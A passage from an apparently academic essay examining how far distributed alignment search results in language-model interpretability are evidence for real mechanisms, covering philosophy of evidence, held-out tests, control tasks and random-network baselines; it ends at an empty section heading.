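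### Whether a learned direction is a part

Biologists had mapped all of the worm's neurons and their connections, so experimenters had a list of candidate parts to test. DAS starts without such a list and selects a direction based on how it affects the output, so the same result would have to establish both that the direction is a part and that it is relevant.

The usual notion of parthood doesn't help us decide which directions are parts of a mechanism, because it counts every direction as a part. According to Baumgartner and Casini, philosophers who write about mechanisms assume that one thing is part of another if the region it occupies lies inside the other's region. A direction in GPT-2 small is a weighted sum over up to 768 neurons, so a typical direction occupies the same region as the entire state.

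Directions that pass the test can also overlap. With only one pair of inputs, the toy network from the founding DAS paper passed along every direction between 14° and 51°. The two extremes are 37° apart, so moving the state one unit along one also moves it cos 37°, or 0.8 units, along the other. This overlap makes it hard to regard them as separate components. A successful patch along one of these directions doesn't single it out, because nearby directions work too.

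Craver and colleagues dropped the parthood condition as uninformative because they take the system to be just the collection of entities involved in the phenomenon. This is reasonable when someone has already identified the entities. DAS users can't drop the condition so easily, because their method creates the candidate entities.

A direction can count as part of a mechanism even if it isn't a neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the variables inside a network to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit before they can discover them. Williams and colleagues go further and reject the idea that a network has one correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

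This is a sensible standard, but a direction cannot meet it just by succeeding at the task used to select it. Physicists take a particle seriously when it explains results other than those that led them to propose it. Similar evidence for a direction would be that earlier components write to it, later components read from it, and it has the same effect in tasks outside the search. Wang and colleagues had such evidence for the position signal in the IOI circuit, because they identified the heads that write it and the heads that use it before anyone trained a subspace to find it.

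Even if a direction is a part, researchers may be wrong about what it represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that carries information, from its content, what that information is about. A typical DAS claim covers both. In the BERT experiment, the search may well have found a vehicle, but its content seems to have been the identities of two words rather than the relation between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that reproduce a network's outputs from those that match its internal steps. IIA provides more evidence about those steps than an ordinary comparison of outputs, because the experimenter changes an internal state. But it scores only outputs, so researchers still have to infer the steps.

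### When the search has already used the evidence

DAS fits a subspace to pairs of inputs, and researchers may then present the fit as evidence for the subspace. Mayo (2014) calls this a use-constructed test, because researchers use the same data to build a hypothesis and to support it. Evidence is "use-novel" if nobody built the hypothesis to fit it, and many philosophers think that only or mainly use-novel evidence supports a hypothesis.

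*Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) discusses Alan Musgrave's objection to the idea that evidential support depends on how a theory was reached. If two scientists reached the same theory by different routes, the same evidence would support it for one but not for the other. This could easily happen with learned directions. Suppose one researcher trains a direction with DAS, another subtracts the average state for singular subjects from the average for plural ones, and both get the same direction. Its IIA is the same in both cases, and it is no more a part of the mechanism in one than in the other. But the second researcher's score is more surprising, because nothing in the averaging favoured directions that work when patched. The direction's history is therefore evidence of how easily the score could have arisen without the variable. Once the researchers learn that their directions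 agree, both can rely on the more surprising result.

Some philosophers take the stricter view that a theory gets no support from evidence it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls this the null support thesis. Ronald Giere argued that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, gets black 300 times, and infers that between 27% and 33% of the tickets are black. The inference is good, although it rests entirely on the draws that suggested it.

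Howson's example works because we already know that the urn contains some fixed proportion of black tickets, and we need the draws only to find out what it is. In an essay on theory change, Worrall explains this by distinguishing support for a specific theory from support for the general theory behind it. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier constructed a theory specifically to account for known irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The irregularities supported that specific theory, given the general theory of motion that both men already accepted, but added no support to the general theory.

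For DAS, the general claim is that some subspace at this site carries the variable, and the specific claim is that this subspace does. A good fit to the training pairs helps identify the subspace if one exists. On Worrall's view, the fit provides no evidence for the general claim, which is usually the one in dispute.

Success on the training data seems to count as evidence when the search could easily have failed. Two points always lie on some straight line, but if a hundred points do, that is evidence that the relation is linear, even though the same points fixed the slope. The success on the equality network's training pairs was evidence in the same way, because the pairs far outnumbered the free parameters and a rival hypothesis failed. In the language models, the parameters outnumbered the pairs, so a good fit to the training pairs is much weaker evidence.

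This agrees with Hitchcock and Sober (2004), who suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that building a theory to fit the data is a defective method only if nothing guards against overfitting (fitting accidental features of the data). In *Model-selection theory*, Steele and Werndl (2018) use a case from climate science to argue that a general ban on using data twice is too crude. Testing a trained subspace on new pairs would address overfitting, but the rule concerns how well a hypothesis fits data, and a subspace can predict the outcome of every patch without being part of the mechanism.

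### Three ways a success can mislead

**The subspace fits the sample.** The search may rely on coincidences in the training pairs, such as a noun that happens to occur mostly with plural subjects. In new pairs, these coincidences are absent or vary at random, so the score falls towards that of a useless patch. New pairs are a good test for this problem, as long as nobody has used them to choose the site, the rank or the starting point.

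**If the class of maps is rich enough, any hypothesis passes.** Suppose the state at some site holds two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and a later layer computes r, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. A researcher wrongly believes that the site already stores r. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, it can re-describe the state (x1, x2) as (r, x2), because r and x2 together determine x1.

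For example, the base (0, 1) has r = 1, and the source (1, 1) has r = 0. In the new description, the base is (1, 1), and replacing its r with the source's gives (0, 1), which translates back to x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. The later layer then treats the inputs as equal, as the hypothesis predicts. The same thing happens for all 16 combinations of base and source, so IIA is 100% and no untested pair could lower it. But the map computed r, which the network had not computed at this site.

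A rotation cannot compute whether x1 and x2 are equal from their values alone, because it only forms weighted sums, and no weighted sum of x1 and x2 has one value whenever they are equal and another whenever they differ. Restricting the map therefore makes a success more informative. Researchers have proved that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can make any algorithm fit any network. However, a rotation of a large state still has much freedom, and the state may already contain many combinations of the inputs.

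**A learned intervention can pass the test for reasons other than relevance.** In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person watches 99 coin flips, then states a theory that lists all the results and predicts heads on the next flip. Another person states the same theory before the first flip, and the first 99 flips match it. Most people would trust the second person's prediction for the 100th flip far more. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so Maher concludes that the second person probably has a reliable method.

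But the method might be a way of controlling the coin. More correct predictions would be further evidence that it is reliable, without showing whether the person foresees the flips or causes them. Similarly, a subspace that keeps working on new pairs gives the experimenter reliable control over the output, perhaps because the network uses the subspace, or because the patch opens a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A patch that merely carries over the source's answer would also keep passing on new pairs of the same design. Pairs like those in the price-range task would reveal that shortcut, but not necessarily the unused pathway.

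More test pairs don't solve the last two problems. Suppose a search passes on new pairs in 95% of the networks that use the hypothesised variable. If it also passes in 5% of the networks that don't use it, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 19. If it passes in 90% of them, because the maps are too flexible or the patch can force the output, a pass raises the odds by only about 6%. Testing the subspace on ten thousand new pairs instead of a hundred gives a more precise IIA, but it doesn't show whether the pass rate in networks that don't use the variable is 5% or 90%.

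## Testing the subspace on cases the search did not see

New pairs can expose a subspace that merely fits coincidences in its training data only if the pairs don't share those coincidences. Suppose a researcher trains a direction for the grammatical number of the subject on phrases such as "The author near the senators", using the same few nouns throughout. If the direction depends on those nouns, new combinations of them won't reveal it, so the researcher also has to change the nouns. The table lists five kinds of new material, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

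| What is new | Example | What a good score makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | The same nouns in new combinations | The direction fits individual training pairs |
| Words, names or entities | "The pilot near the dancers" | It depends on particular words |
| Templates | "Yesterday the pilot beside the dancers" | It depends on fixed wording or token positions |
| Constructions | "The pilot who admired the dancers" | It works in only one type of sentence |
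| Behaviours | Predicting "herself" or "themselves" instead of "is" or "are" | It affects only the answers used in training |

The order is only rough, because each change removes a different coincidence. A direction may work in a new construction and still depend on the training nouns, so a strong test changes several things at once. Failures are also harder to interpret lower in the table. If a direction stops working in a new construction, the search may have overfitted, or the network may process that construction differently.

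### Keeping the test data out of the search

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, divides each task's data into four sets to keep test data out of the choice of site and settings. Researchers find a subspace on the training set and tune their settings on the validation set. They can try out methods on a public test set, but they never see a private one. They upload their site and alignment map, and the benchmark computes the score on the private set. It also fixes which source input is paired with which base input, so researchers can't pick easier pairs.

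If the best of many sites scored high by luck, its advantage disappears on data that wasn't used to choose it. For indirect object identification (IOI), the private set also contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

DAS fails on some of the benchmark's tasks. One task tests the hypothesis that language models use a variable for carrying the one when they add two-digit numbers. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32, which is not the correct answer to either sum. Averaged over layers, DAS reached an IIA of 31% in Google's Gemma-2 2B and 52% in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues judge the Gemma result to be at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. The models may have no such variable, or they may store it in a form that a linear subspace cannot capture.

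DAS did much better on multiple-choice questions, even with only about 100 examples. The search was for a variable that holds the position of the right answer, and IIA at the best layer was 93–96% in three models. A shortage of data therefore probably doesn't explain the failure on addition.

Researchers who generate sentences from templates can also put training pairs into the test set by accident. For *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) generated sentences for 15 grammatical constructions and intended to keep the training and test sentences separate. Tanyel and Ayvaz built tasks from the same material and found that in three of them, 5 to 8 of the 50 test pairs also occurred in training. They rebuilt the two tasks with the most overlap and again compared the learned effects with the same reference value. The result of this comparison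 changed in 3 of 28 cases.

The number of test pairs can also overstate the evidence. In six of Tanyel and Ayvaz's sentiment tasks, all the pairs came from only 10 to 21 sentences, so the pairs were not all independent cases. If the claim is that a direction works for new names or templates, the margin of error should reflect how much the score varies between names or templates.

### Training on two names

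Makelov and colleagues used a fairly demanding split for the IOI task. They divided 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places equally between training and test, and used two sentence templates for training and a third for testing. With only one test template, however, one cannot tell how much the result varies between templates.

They also tested DAS with very limited training data. They expected it to find a working direction in every layer by exploiting accidental differences between the few fixed states it had to fit. They trained directions on sentences with only two names and one template, at every layer, in both the residual stream and the MLP layers, and compared them with directions trained on the full dataset. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% removes the preference and anything higher reverses it.

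The directions trained on two names did overfit, and their effect was much larger on the training data than on a test set with all the names and templates. But the expectation about layers was wrong. The effect was largest around layer 8, between the S-Inhibition heads that write the position signal and the Name Mover heads that read it. In some other layers it was above zero but small, and no larger than the effect of directions trained on the full data.

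This is some reassurance that DAS with one dimension can't produce a strong effect just anywhere in GPT-2 small. The small dataset inflated the score mainly where the network was already passing on the relevant information. The result may not hold for subspaces with hundreds of dimensions, which give the search far more freedom. A large effect in the right layer also doesn't prove that the network ordinarily relies on the subspace. Makelov and colleagues argue that a direction they found in the MLP of layer 8 works through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

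### New prompts and new answers in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues tested whether the subspaces they had found in Alpaca for the price-range task still worked when the prompt changed. In one test, they trained only on prompts with a range from $5.49 to $8.49, then changed the range to $2.51 to $5.51. An amount of $4.00 is below the old lower limit but above the new one, so a direction tied to particular amounts should fail. In another, they put irrelevant text generated with GPT-4 before the instructions. They also asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

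| Test | Alpaca's own accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Range used in training | 94% | 94% |
| New range | 95% | 95% |
| Irrelevant text before the instructions | 84% | 83% |
| "True" and "False" as answers | 84% | 83% |

For comparison, the best IIA for the causal model with both limits was 86% on the original prompts. The scores in the table are maxima over all the sites tested, so they don't show whether the same sites kept working. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the pattern of IIA across layers and tokens in each new case with the original pattern. The correlation was 0.94 for the new range, 0.99 for the irrelevant text and 0.87 for the new answers.

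Changing the answer words is the most informative of these tests, because a subspace that only made "Yes" more likely would not produce "True". It also helped to distinguish subspaces that contain the variable from those that contain the answer. Most of the mismatch with the original pattern came from the top three layers at the last token, and when Wu and colleagues left these out, the correlation rose to 0.92. The subspaces there probably contain the answer word, while those in earlier layers contain something that the model can turn into either pair of answers.

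They also tested 1,000 inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, where the best IIA was still 71%. They suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. A fairer baseline for the 71% is roughly 50%, rather than the model's 0% accuracy on these inputs. A patch with no effect would leave the wrong answer in place. Because there are only two possible answers, the wrong one matches the hypothesis's prediction whenever the patch should flip the answer, which was about half the time on the original prompts.

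Testing on the changed prompts can show that a subspace is spurious. On an untrained network with the same architecture as Alpaca, the search reached an IIA of up to 69%, but the IIA fell to 0% on all of Wu and colleagues' robustness checks.

### Transfer between constructions

Linguists have long argued that some very different sentences share an underlying structure, which makes them a good test of transfer. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so nothing needs to follow the verb. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it needs an object such as "him". "It was the boy that the man liked" also has a filler and a gap, although it looks different from the first sentence. If a language model uses one variable for all such sentences, a direction trained on some constructions should work on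 others.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) trained single directions in Pythia-1.4b on six of seven constructions and tested them on the seventh. They measured how much each patch raised the odds of the source's continuation over the base's, and took the best layer at each token.

They compared the transfer with two control tasks whose sentences have no filler. One tested agreement between subject and verb. The other had the same possible answers as many of the filler-gap sentences, a full stop or "him", but the right answer depended on whether the verb takes an object, as "liked" does and "ran" does not. A direction that merely made a full stop more likely should also work on this second control. In sentences with one clause, the effect on the held-out constructions was significantly larger than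 the effect on either control at every token position they tested. The second control is most informative at the verb. Before the verb, its base and source sentences do not differ in any way that affects the answer, so a patch there would do little whatever the direction represents.

The transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing ("who" to "what"), even within the same construction. Directions trained on sentences with one clause also lost much of their effect in the middle of sentences with two clauses, but recovered towards the final verb. Common constructions, such as relative clauses, benefited less from training on the others. Boguraev and colleagues' explanation is that common constructions appear often enough in training for the model to develop separate mechanisms for them, while rare ones rely on mechanisms developed for similar, more common sentences.

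This explanation is plausible, but overfitting would also weaken transfer. Whole-state patching can help separate the two, because it has no learned parameters and so cannot overfit. If it still works on the new sentences but the learned direction does not, the information is still at the site and the direction does not capture it.

Kumon and Yanaka made this comparison in Pythia-1B. They also criticised the earlier study's test with persons and things because some answer words occurred in both training and test. Their own sentences drew on a vocabulary of 4,275 words and had several possible answers. They again held out one construction at a time, but tested it on two sets of sentences, one using the training vocabulary and the other using entirely different words and another template.

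The learned directions did not generalize to the test set with different words, although whole-state patching produced a similar pattern of effects on the training and test sets. Changing the learning rate or the length of training made little difference. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the directions had probably overfitted to features of the training set. Directions in the outputs of individual attention heads agreed better with whole-state patching, though their effects were still smaller on the unfamiliar words. A head's output has far fewer dimensions than the full state, which leaves less room for overfitting.

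Both of Kumon and Yanaka's test sets had a construction that was not used in the search, so unfamiliar words may have mattered more than the unfamiliar construction. Success on a held-out construction is therefore weaker evidence if the words are the same as in training.

Kumon and Yanaka also tested a new behaviour, using whole attention heads instead of learned directions. Whole-state patching had identified three heads important for predicting the word after a filler-gap sentence. They multiplied the outputs of these heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and measured how often the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Amplifying the heads improved or maintained accuracy on sentences with fillers, including types the original search had not covered, such as those with a missing subject. But it also helped with other phenomena, including quantifiers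 and long-distance subject-verb agreement. The heads may therefore track sentence structure more generally, and a researcher who had tested only filler-gap sentences would have described their role too narrowly.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Most of these tests score a patch on whether it changes the output, so a subspace could do well on them even if it carried several other variables along with the intended one. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, also requires the patch to leave other things unchanged. Mueller and colleagues include a part of RAVEL about cities, where the variables are a city's country, continent and language.

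Suppose a researcher believes that a subspace encodes a city's country, and patches it from a source text about Tokyo into a base prompt about Paris. The patch should change the answer from "France" to "Japan" if the base prompt is about the country, but leave the answer as "Europe" if it is about the continent. In Mueller and colleagues' version, half of the base prompts are about the target attribute and half are about another one. The source is either a prompt about a different attribute from the base prompt or a random Wikipedia sentence that mentions the source city, so a patch can't succeed by copying the source's next word.

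Whole-state patching fails this test by design. If it replaces everything the network has stored about Paris with what it has stored about Tokyo, the answer about the country correctly becomes "Japan", but the answer about the continent wrongly becomes "Asia". A patch that does nothing makes the opposite mistakes. Each is right on about half of the prompts:

| Patch | Prompt about the country | Prompt about the continent |
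|---|---|---|
| Replaces the whole state | "Japan" (right) | "Asia" (wrong) |
| Has no effect | "France" (wrong) | "Europe" (right) |
| Replaces only the country | "Japan" (right) | "Europe" (right) |

The results fit this reasoning. A useless patch would score 50%. Averaged over layers, whole-state patching scored 46–52% for the three attributes in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, while DAS scored 54–75%. At the best layer, DAS scored 61–84%. DAS did best on the continent in Gemma and worst on the country in Llama. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that the attributes can be separated, with weaker support in Llama, but the separation is far from complete.

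On pairs like these, a learned subspace should do better than whole-state patching, because the hypothesis predicts a change that replacing the whole state cannot produce. If the base and source differ only in the target variable, the subspace should have no such advantage. Researchers who compare the two methods therefore need to report how they built the pairs.

### Why an effect shared by all cases survives

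Even a demanding split can expose a subspace's reliance only on features that differ between the training and test cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz demonstrated this by training single directions on the state after the last layer at the final token. Replacing this entire state with the source's reproduces the source's output exactly, so it has the same effect as replacing the whole input, called the total effect. Yet directions trained with cross-entropy often changed the output by more than the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the excess mainly to the training loss, which keeps rewarding larger effects.

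If the excess came from fitting particular training sentences, it should disappear on new ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this in up to fourteen models, counting each task in each model as one case. They also checked whether an excess was possible by using the training pairs to find the direction with the largest effect, then measuring that direction's effect on the test pairs.

| Test | Cases where an excess was possible | Cases where DAS showed one |
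|---|---|---|
| IOI, new templates | 13 | 13 |
| RAVEL, new prompts | 224 | 223 |
| Kumon and Yanaka's constructions, no strings shared with training | 196 | 172 |
| Kumon and Yanaka's constructions, new words and templates | 97 (of 210) | 90 |
| Sentiment, trained on film reviews and tested on another template | 60 (of 121) | 54 |

The IOI test used five templates that were not used in the search, but only two names. The RAVEL test used new prompts but did not require other attributes to stay unchanged, as the benchmark does. Base and source had the same prompt, so the source's own answer was the correct one. The 223 successes therefore don't show that the directions isolated an attribute.

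To see why the excess survives, we can split the effect of a direction d on entity i, such as a name or a city, into two parts:

effect on entity i = s(d) + r_i(d)

Here s(d) is the average effect over all entities, and r_i(d) is the deviation for entity i. The search may choose a direction for which the deviations happen to be large and positive on the training entities. On new entities from the same population, the deviations average zero, so the expected effect is s(d). But s(d) includes everything the patch does to all entities alike, whether or not the network works that way without the patch.

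For example, suppose that replacing the whole input changes the logit difference by 4. Patching along a learned direction changes it by 8 on the training names, of which 1 comes from peculiarities of those names and 3 from extra attention that the patch causes for every name. Testing on new names removes the part due to overfitting, so the effect falls to 7, but this is still 3 more than the effect of replacing the whole input.

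The last two tests in the table do not solve the problem, because their splits reduced the whole effect of DAS, not just the excess. The median effect was 0.45 times the total effect on Kumon and Yanaka's new words and templates, and 0.83 times on the sentiment task. An excess was still possible in only about half of the cases, but in those cases DAS nearly always showed one. An effect below the total effect on a new construction can therefore still include a contribution from the search that poor transfer hides.

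Tanyel and Ayvaz ran these held-out tests only on the final state, so the counts don't show how often the same thing happens at earlier sites. But the argument about shared effects applies at any site. New inputs cannot remove an effect that doesn't depend on the input, so detecting it requires changing something else, such as the labels, the network or the kind of patch.

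## Control tasks, untrained networks and networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can detect effects that tests on new inputs would miss by running the same search where it should fail, either with arbitrary labels or on a network that never learned the task. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the real task is weaker evidence. They can also run it on a network whose algorithm they know and check whether it finds the right location.

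### Arbitrary labels for probes

Control tasks come from research on probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal state. An accurate probe may be reading the part of speech from the state, or it may have learned during training which words are nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials.

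*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build a control task in two steps. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabels the corpus to match, so "walk" might be labelled an adverb wherever it occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, but a probe can memorise them because each word always has the same one. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones with similar accuracy.

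Selectivity depends on the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise the words and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar ones, which would not be the best strategy for real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method with an accuracy of 94.28% on the real task and 74.48% on the control. The difference, a selectivity of 19.8 points, would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a state cannot contain information about random labels. A state that identifies the word contains what a probe needs to look up the word's label.

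One remedy is to design the control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could perform well from a state's position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can still learn which positions succeed more often, but not which states at a position succeed. The real probes' AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) was higher than the second control's by 0.284 on average in one model and 0.263 in another, so the probes used information beyond position.

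### Arbitrary labels for a trained patch

In CausalGym, Arora and colleagues applied control tasks to interventions. They built the benchmark by turning sentences from SyntaxGym, a collection of grammatical tests, into templates that generate many pairs of sentences. The 29 tasks cover agreement, words such as "any" that need a negation, sentences that mislead the reader at first, the state of unfinished clauses, and dependencies between distant words.

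In one task, the sentence "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" should continue with "any", and the same sentence with "The" in place of "No" should continue with "some". The score measures how far a patch shifts the odds from the base's answer to the source's:

score = log(odds of the source's answer after the patch / its odds before the patch)

If "some" was four times as likely as "any" before the patch and "any" is twice as likely as "some" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 8, and the score is log 8, or about 2.1.

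For the control task, Arora and colleagues kept the sentences but replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give", so in the gender task, for example, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". They then trained a new direction to move the odds between these words. A fair comparison requires the same sites, rank, learning rate and number of training steps for both searches, and the same number of random starts if only the best one counts.

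Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this one keeps the two classes of sentence. The state may well record whether the sentence began with "No", so the search only has to connect that difference to two words unrelated to it, without memorising anything. A high control score therefore shows that the search can force an answer the network would not normally give, not that the variable is absent from the state.

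CausalGym calculates selectivity by subtracting the control score from the real score at each site, taking the largest difference in each layer and averaging over layers. Suppose that in one layer, DAS scores 6 at the subject with the real answers and 5 with the arbitrary ones, while at the verb it scores 4 and 1. The layer's score is 6, from the subject, but its selectivity is 3, from the verb. Subtracting the best control score from the best real score would give 1.

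On the "any" task above, in a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, DAS had a score of 5.16 and a selectivity of 0.66. Selectivity uses the best difference in each layer, so the difference at the top-scoring sites averaged at most 0.66, and the control score there averaged at least 5.16 − 0.66 = 4.50. DAS therefore shifted the odds by a factor of about 174 for the real answers and at least 90 for the arbitrary ones. Whole-state patching scored 2.09, with a selectivity of 1.93, so it affected the real answers much less than DAS did but hardly affected the arbitrary ones.

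The averages over all 29 tasks show a similar pattern. Each cell gives the score and then the selectivity.

| Model size | DAS | Linear probe's direction | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 million parameters | 5.82 / 2.75 | 2.22 / 2.63 | 1.80 / 2.03 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 / 3.34 | 3.66 / 4.24 | 3.17 / 3.09 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 / 2.48 | 3.42 / 3.79 | 2.91 / 2.85 |

The control removes about half of DAS's score in the smallest of these models and three quarters in the largest, while the other two methods lose little or nothing. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

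Tanyel and Ayvaz used the published tables to compare DAS with whole-state patching. For each task, they divided the selectivity of DAS by that of whole-state patching, then took the median over tasks at each of the nine model sizes. The medians ranged from 0.52 to 1.70 and exceeded 1 only in the two smallest models, with 14 and 31 million parameters. In the other seven, DAS was no more selective than whole-state patching on the median task, although it scored much higher. They also found that the benchmark's code can read the wrong token on 19 of the 29 tasks, though not on the "any" task, so the published averages should be read with some caution.

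### What selectivity leaves out

The real score and the control score come from separately trained directions, so selectivity does not divide the real score into a genuine part and an artefact. The direction for "any" and "some" might work entirely through the network's usual mechanism, even if another direction can force "dog" and "give" almost as strongly. The high control score shows only that the real score would not have been surprising even without such a mechanism.

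Selectivity can also be higher than the score, as it is for the linear probe in the table. With "ever" and "never" as the answers, whole-state patching in the model with 31 million parameters scored 2.15 but had a selectivity of 2.50, so the control score must have averaged −0.35 or lower at the sites that determined its selectivity. The patch moved the odds of "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction, and subtracting the negative control score raised the selectivity. This increase is not evidence in favor of the site. DAS is less likely to benefit from such accidents because it is trained to move the arbitrary answers in the right direction. An experimenter can avoid the problem by counting negative control scores as zero or by repeating the control with several pairs of words.

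Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the more basic limitation that control tasks adjust for a whole task, not for a single site. CausalGym does subtract a control score at each site, but that score measures how far a search there can shift the network's output between two arbitrary words, not how much of the real effect the network itself produces there. Suppose whole-state patching has no effect at some site, while DAS scores 2 with the real answers and 1 with the arbitrary ones, perhaps because the real answers fit the sentence and are easier to shift. The selectivity is then 1, even though patching the whole state changes nothing.

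### Networks that never learned the task

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested so many places, without correcting for the number of tests, that some seemed to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this case to argue that researchers should run their whole analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. If the analysis still returns an explanation, that explanation is a false positive, like the salmon's apparent response.

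Correcting for the number of tests was enough for the fish, but it often isn't for neural networks, because a random network can produce effects much larger than chance. The paper therefore recommends comparing the trained network with null models, which keep some of its properties but destroy the computation under study. The table lists the paper's main suggestions and what each can test with DAS.

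| Null model | What a high DAS score on it would suggest |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the search are enough |
| Trained word embeddings, all later layers random | The words' own vectors are enough |
| One block random, the rest trained | The search doesn't need what that block learned |
| An early checkpoint from training | The effect came before the ability |
| Shuffled labels | The search can fit pairs that follow no rule |

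With shuffled labels, the relevant comparison is between scores on the training pairs, since there is no rule that could generalize to new pairs. The paper also suggests rotating the state at random. This control is useful for methods that depend on particular neurons but poor for DAS, which can find the same subspace in the new coordinates if the rotation is undone before the next layer.

To test a result, the experimenter runs the complete search on the trained network and on B null models drawn at random. The p-value is

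p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If no null model does as well as the trained network, p is 1/(B + 1), the smallest value the test can give. With 20 null models this is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are enough for the usual threshold of 0.05. But if one null model matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 null models, p stays below 0.05 even if four of them match it.

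The complete search includes every choice the experimenter made by looking at scores. Someone who tried 50 sites and reported the best should also take the best of 50 in each null model. Testing each site separately and correcting for 50 tests would require p-values of 0.001 or less, and so at least 999 null models. The paper points out that some null models need no more than one run of the network, but DAS must be trained again for each. The founding DAS paper reported 1,105 seconds for one layer, and at that rate 20 searches take about six hours.

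### Why random networks can pass

In the dead salmon paper's experiments, linear probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than random guessing. But no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

The paper warns against concluding that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of this information is present in the word embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers. In a test of geographical knowledge, a probe on the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. After the embeddings passed through random layers, a probe on the final state still explained about 38%. The trained network did significantly better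 by its final layers, so training added something, but a comparison with random guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

DAS can use the same information. It needs a state that differs between the two kinds of input, and later layers that turn a change in this state into a change in the output. A random network often provides both, because attention still mixes information between tokens and the residual stream still carries it to the end. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect at every training checkpoint of Pythia-1b they examined, even at initialisation, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' result on an untrained Alpaca. Both studies used linear maps, and non-linear ones fit random networks much more easily.

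A trained network has to beat this baseline, but doing so is only weak evidence for a mechanism. Training changes almost everything about a network, including how strongly its output reacts to changes in its state, so a patch could have a larger effect for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. The paper calls the test a low bar. Tanyel and Ayvaz's objection also applies, because a comparison with a random network doesn't show how much the trained network itself produces at the site.

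Comparing where the effects occur is more informative. In the "any" task, Arora and colleagues found a strong effect at the main verb after 1,000 training steps, at the auxiliary verb after 2,000 and at the word "that" after 3,000. Directions from linear probes, which are trained without using the effects of patches, largely matched DAS on which words mattered most in each layer. Because the pattern develops during training and also appears with another method, the search alone would not easily explain it.

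### A working direction in a random layer

Makelov and colleagues randomised only one component, to examine the direction that DAS had found in the layer 8 MLP. They suspected that the direction was spurious because Wang and colleagues' analysis of the IOI circuit had found no important role for this MLP.

Makelov and colleagues gave a substitute MLP random weights, scaled so that its outputs were the same size as the real MLP's. Replacing the real MLP might have made the model produce nonsense, so they left it running and fed the same residual stream to the random MLP. They trained a direction in the random MLP's hidden state, patched along it, and added to the model only the resulting change in the random MLP's output. This direction reduced the model's preference for the right name more than the original direction had.

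This works because of the layer's position in the network. The S-Inhibition heads have already written the order of the names into the residual stream, so the hidden state of a random MLP also differs between the two orders. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that the Name Mover heads read in the next layers. DAS only has to find a direction in the hidden state that connects this difference to the direction those heads read. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the existence of such a direction depends less on the MLP's contents than on its position.

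This control is more specific than randomising the whole network because it leaves everything around the random layer intact. It shows that success at this site requires nothing the MLP learned, though the trained MLP may still use the information. The control doesn't suit the residual stream, which has no weights of its own to randomise.

### Networks with a known algorithm

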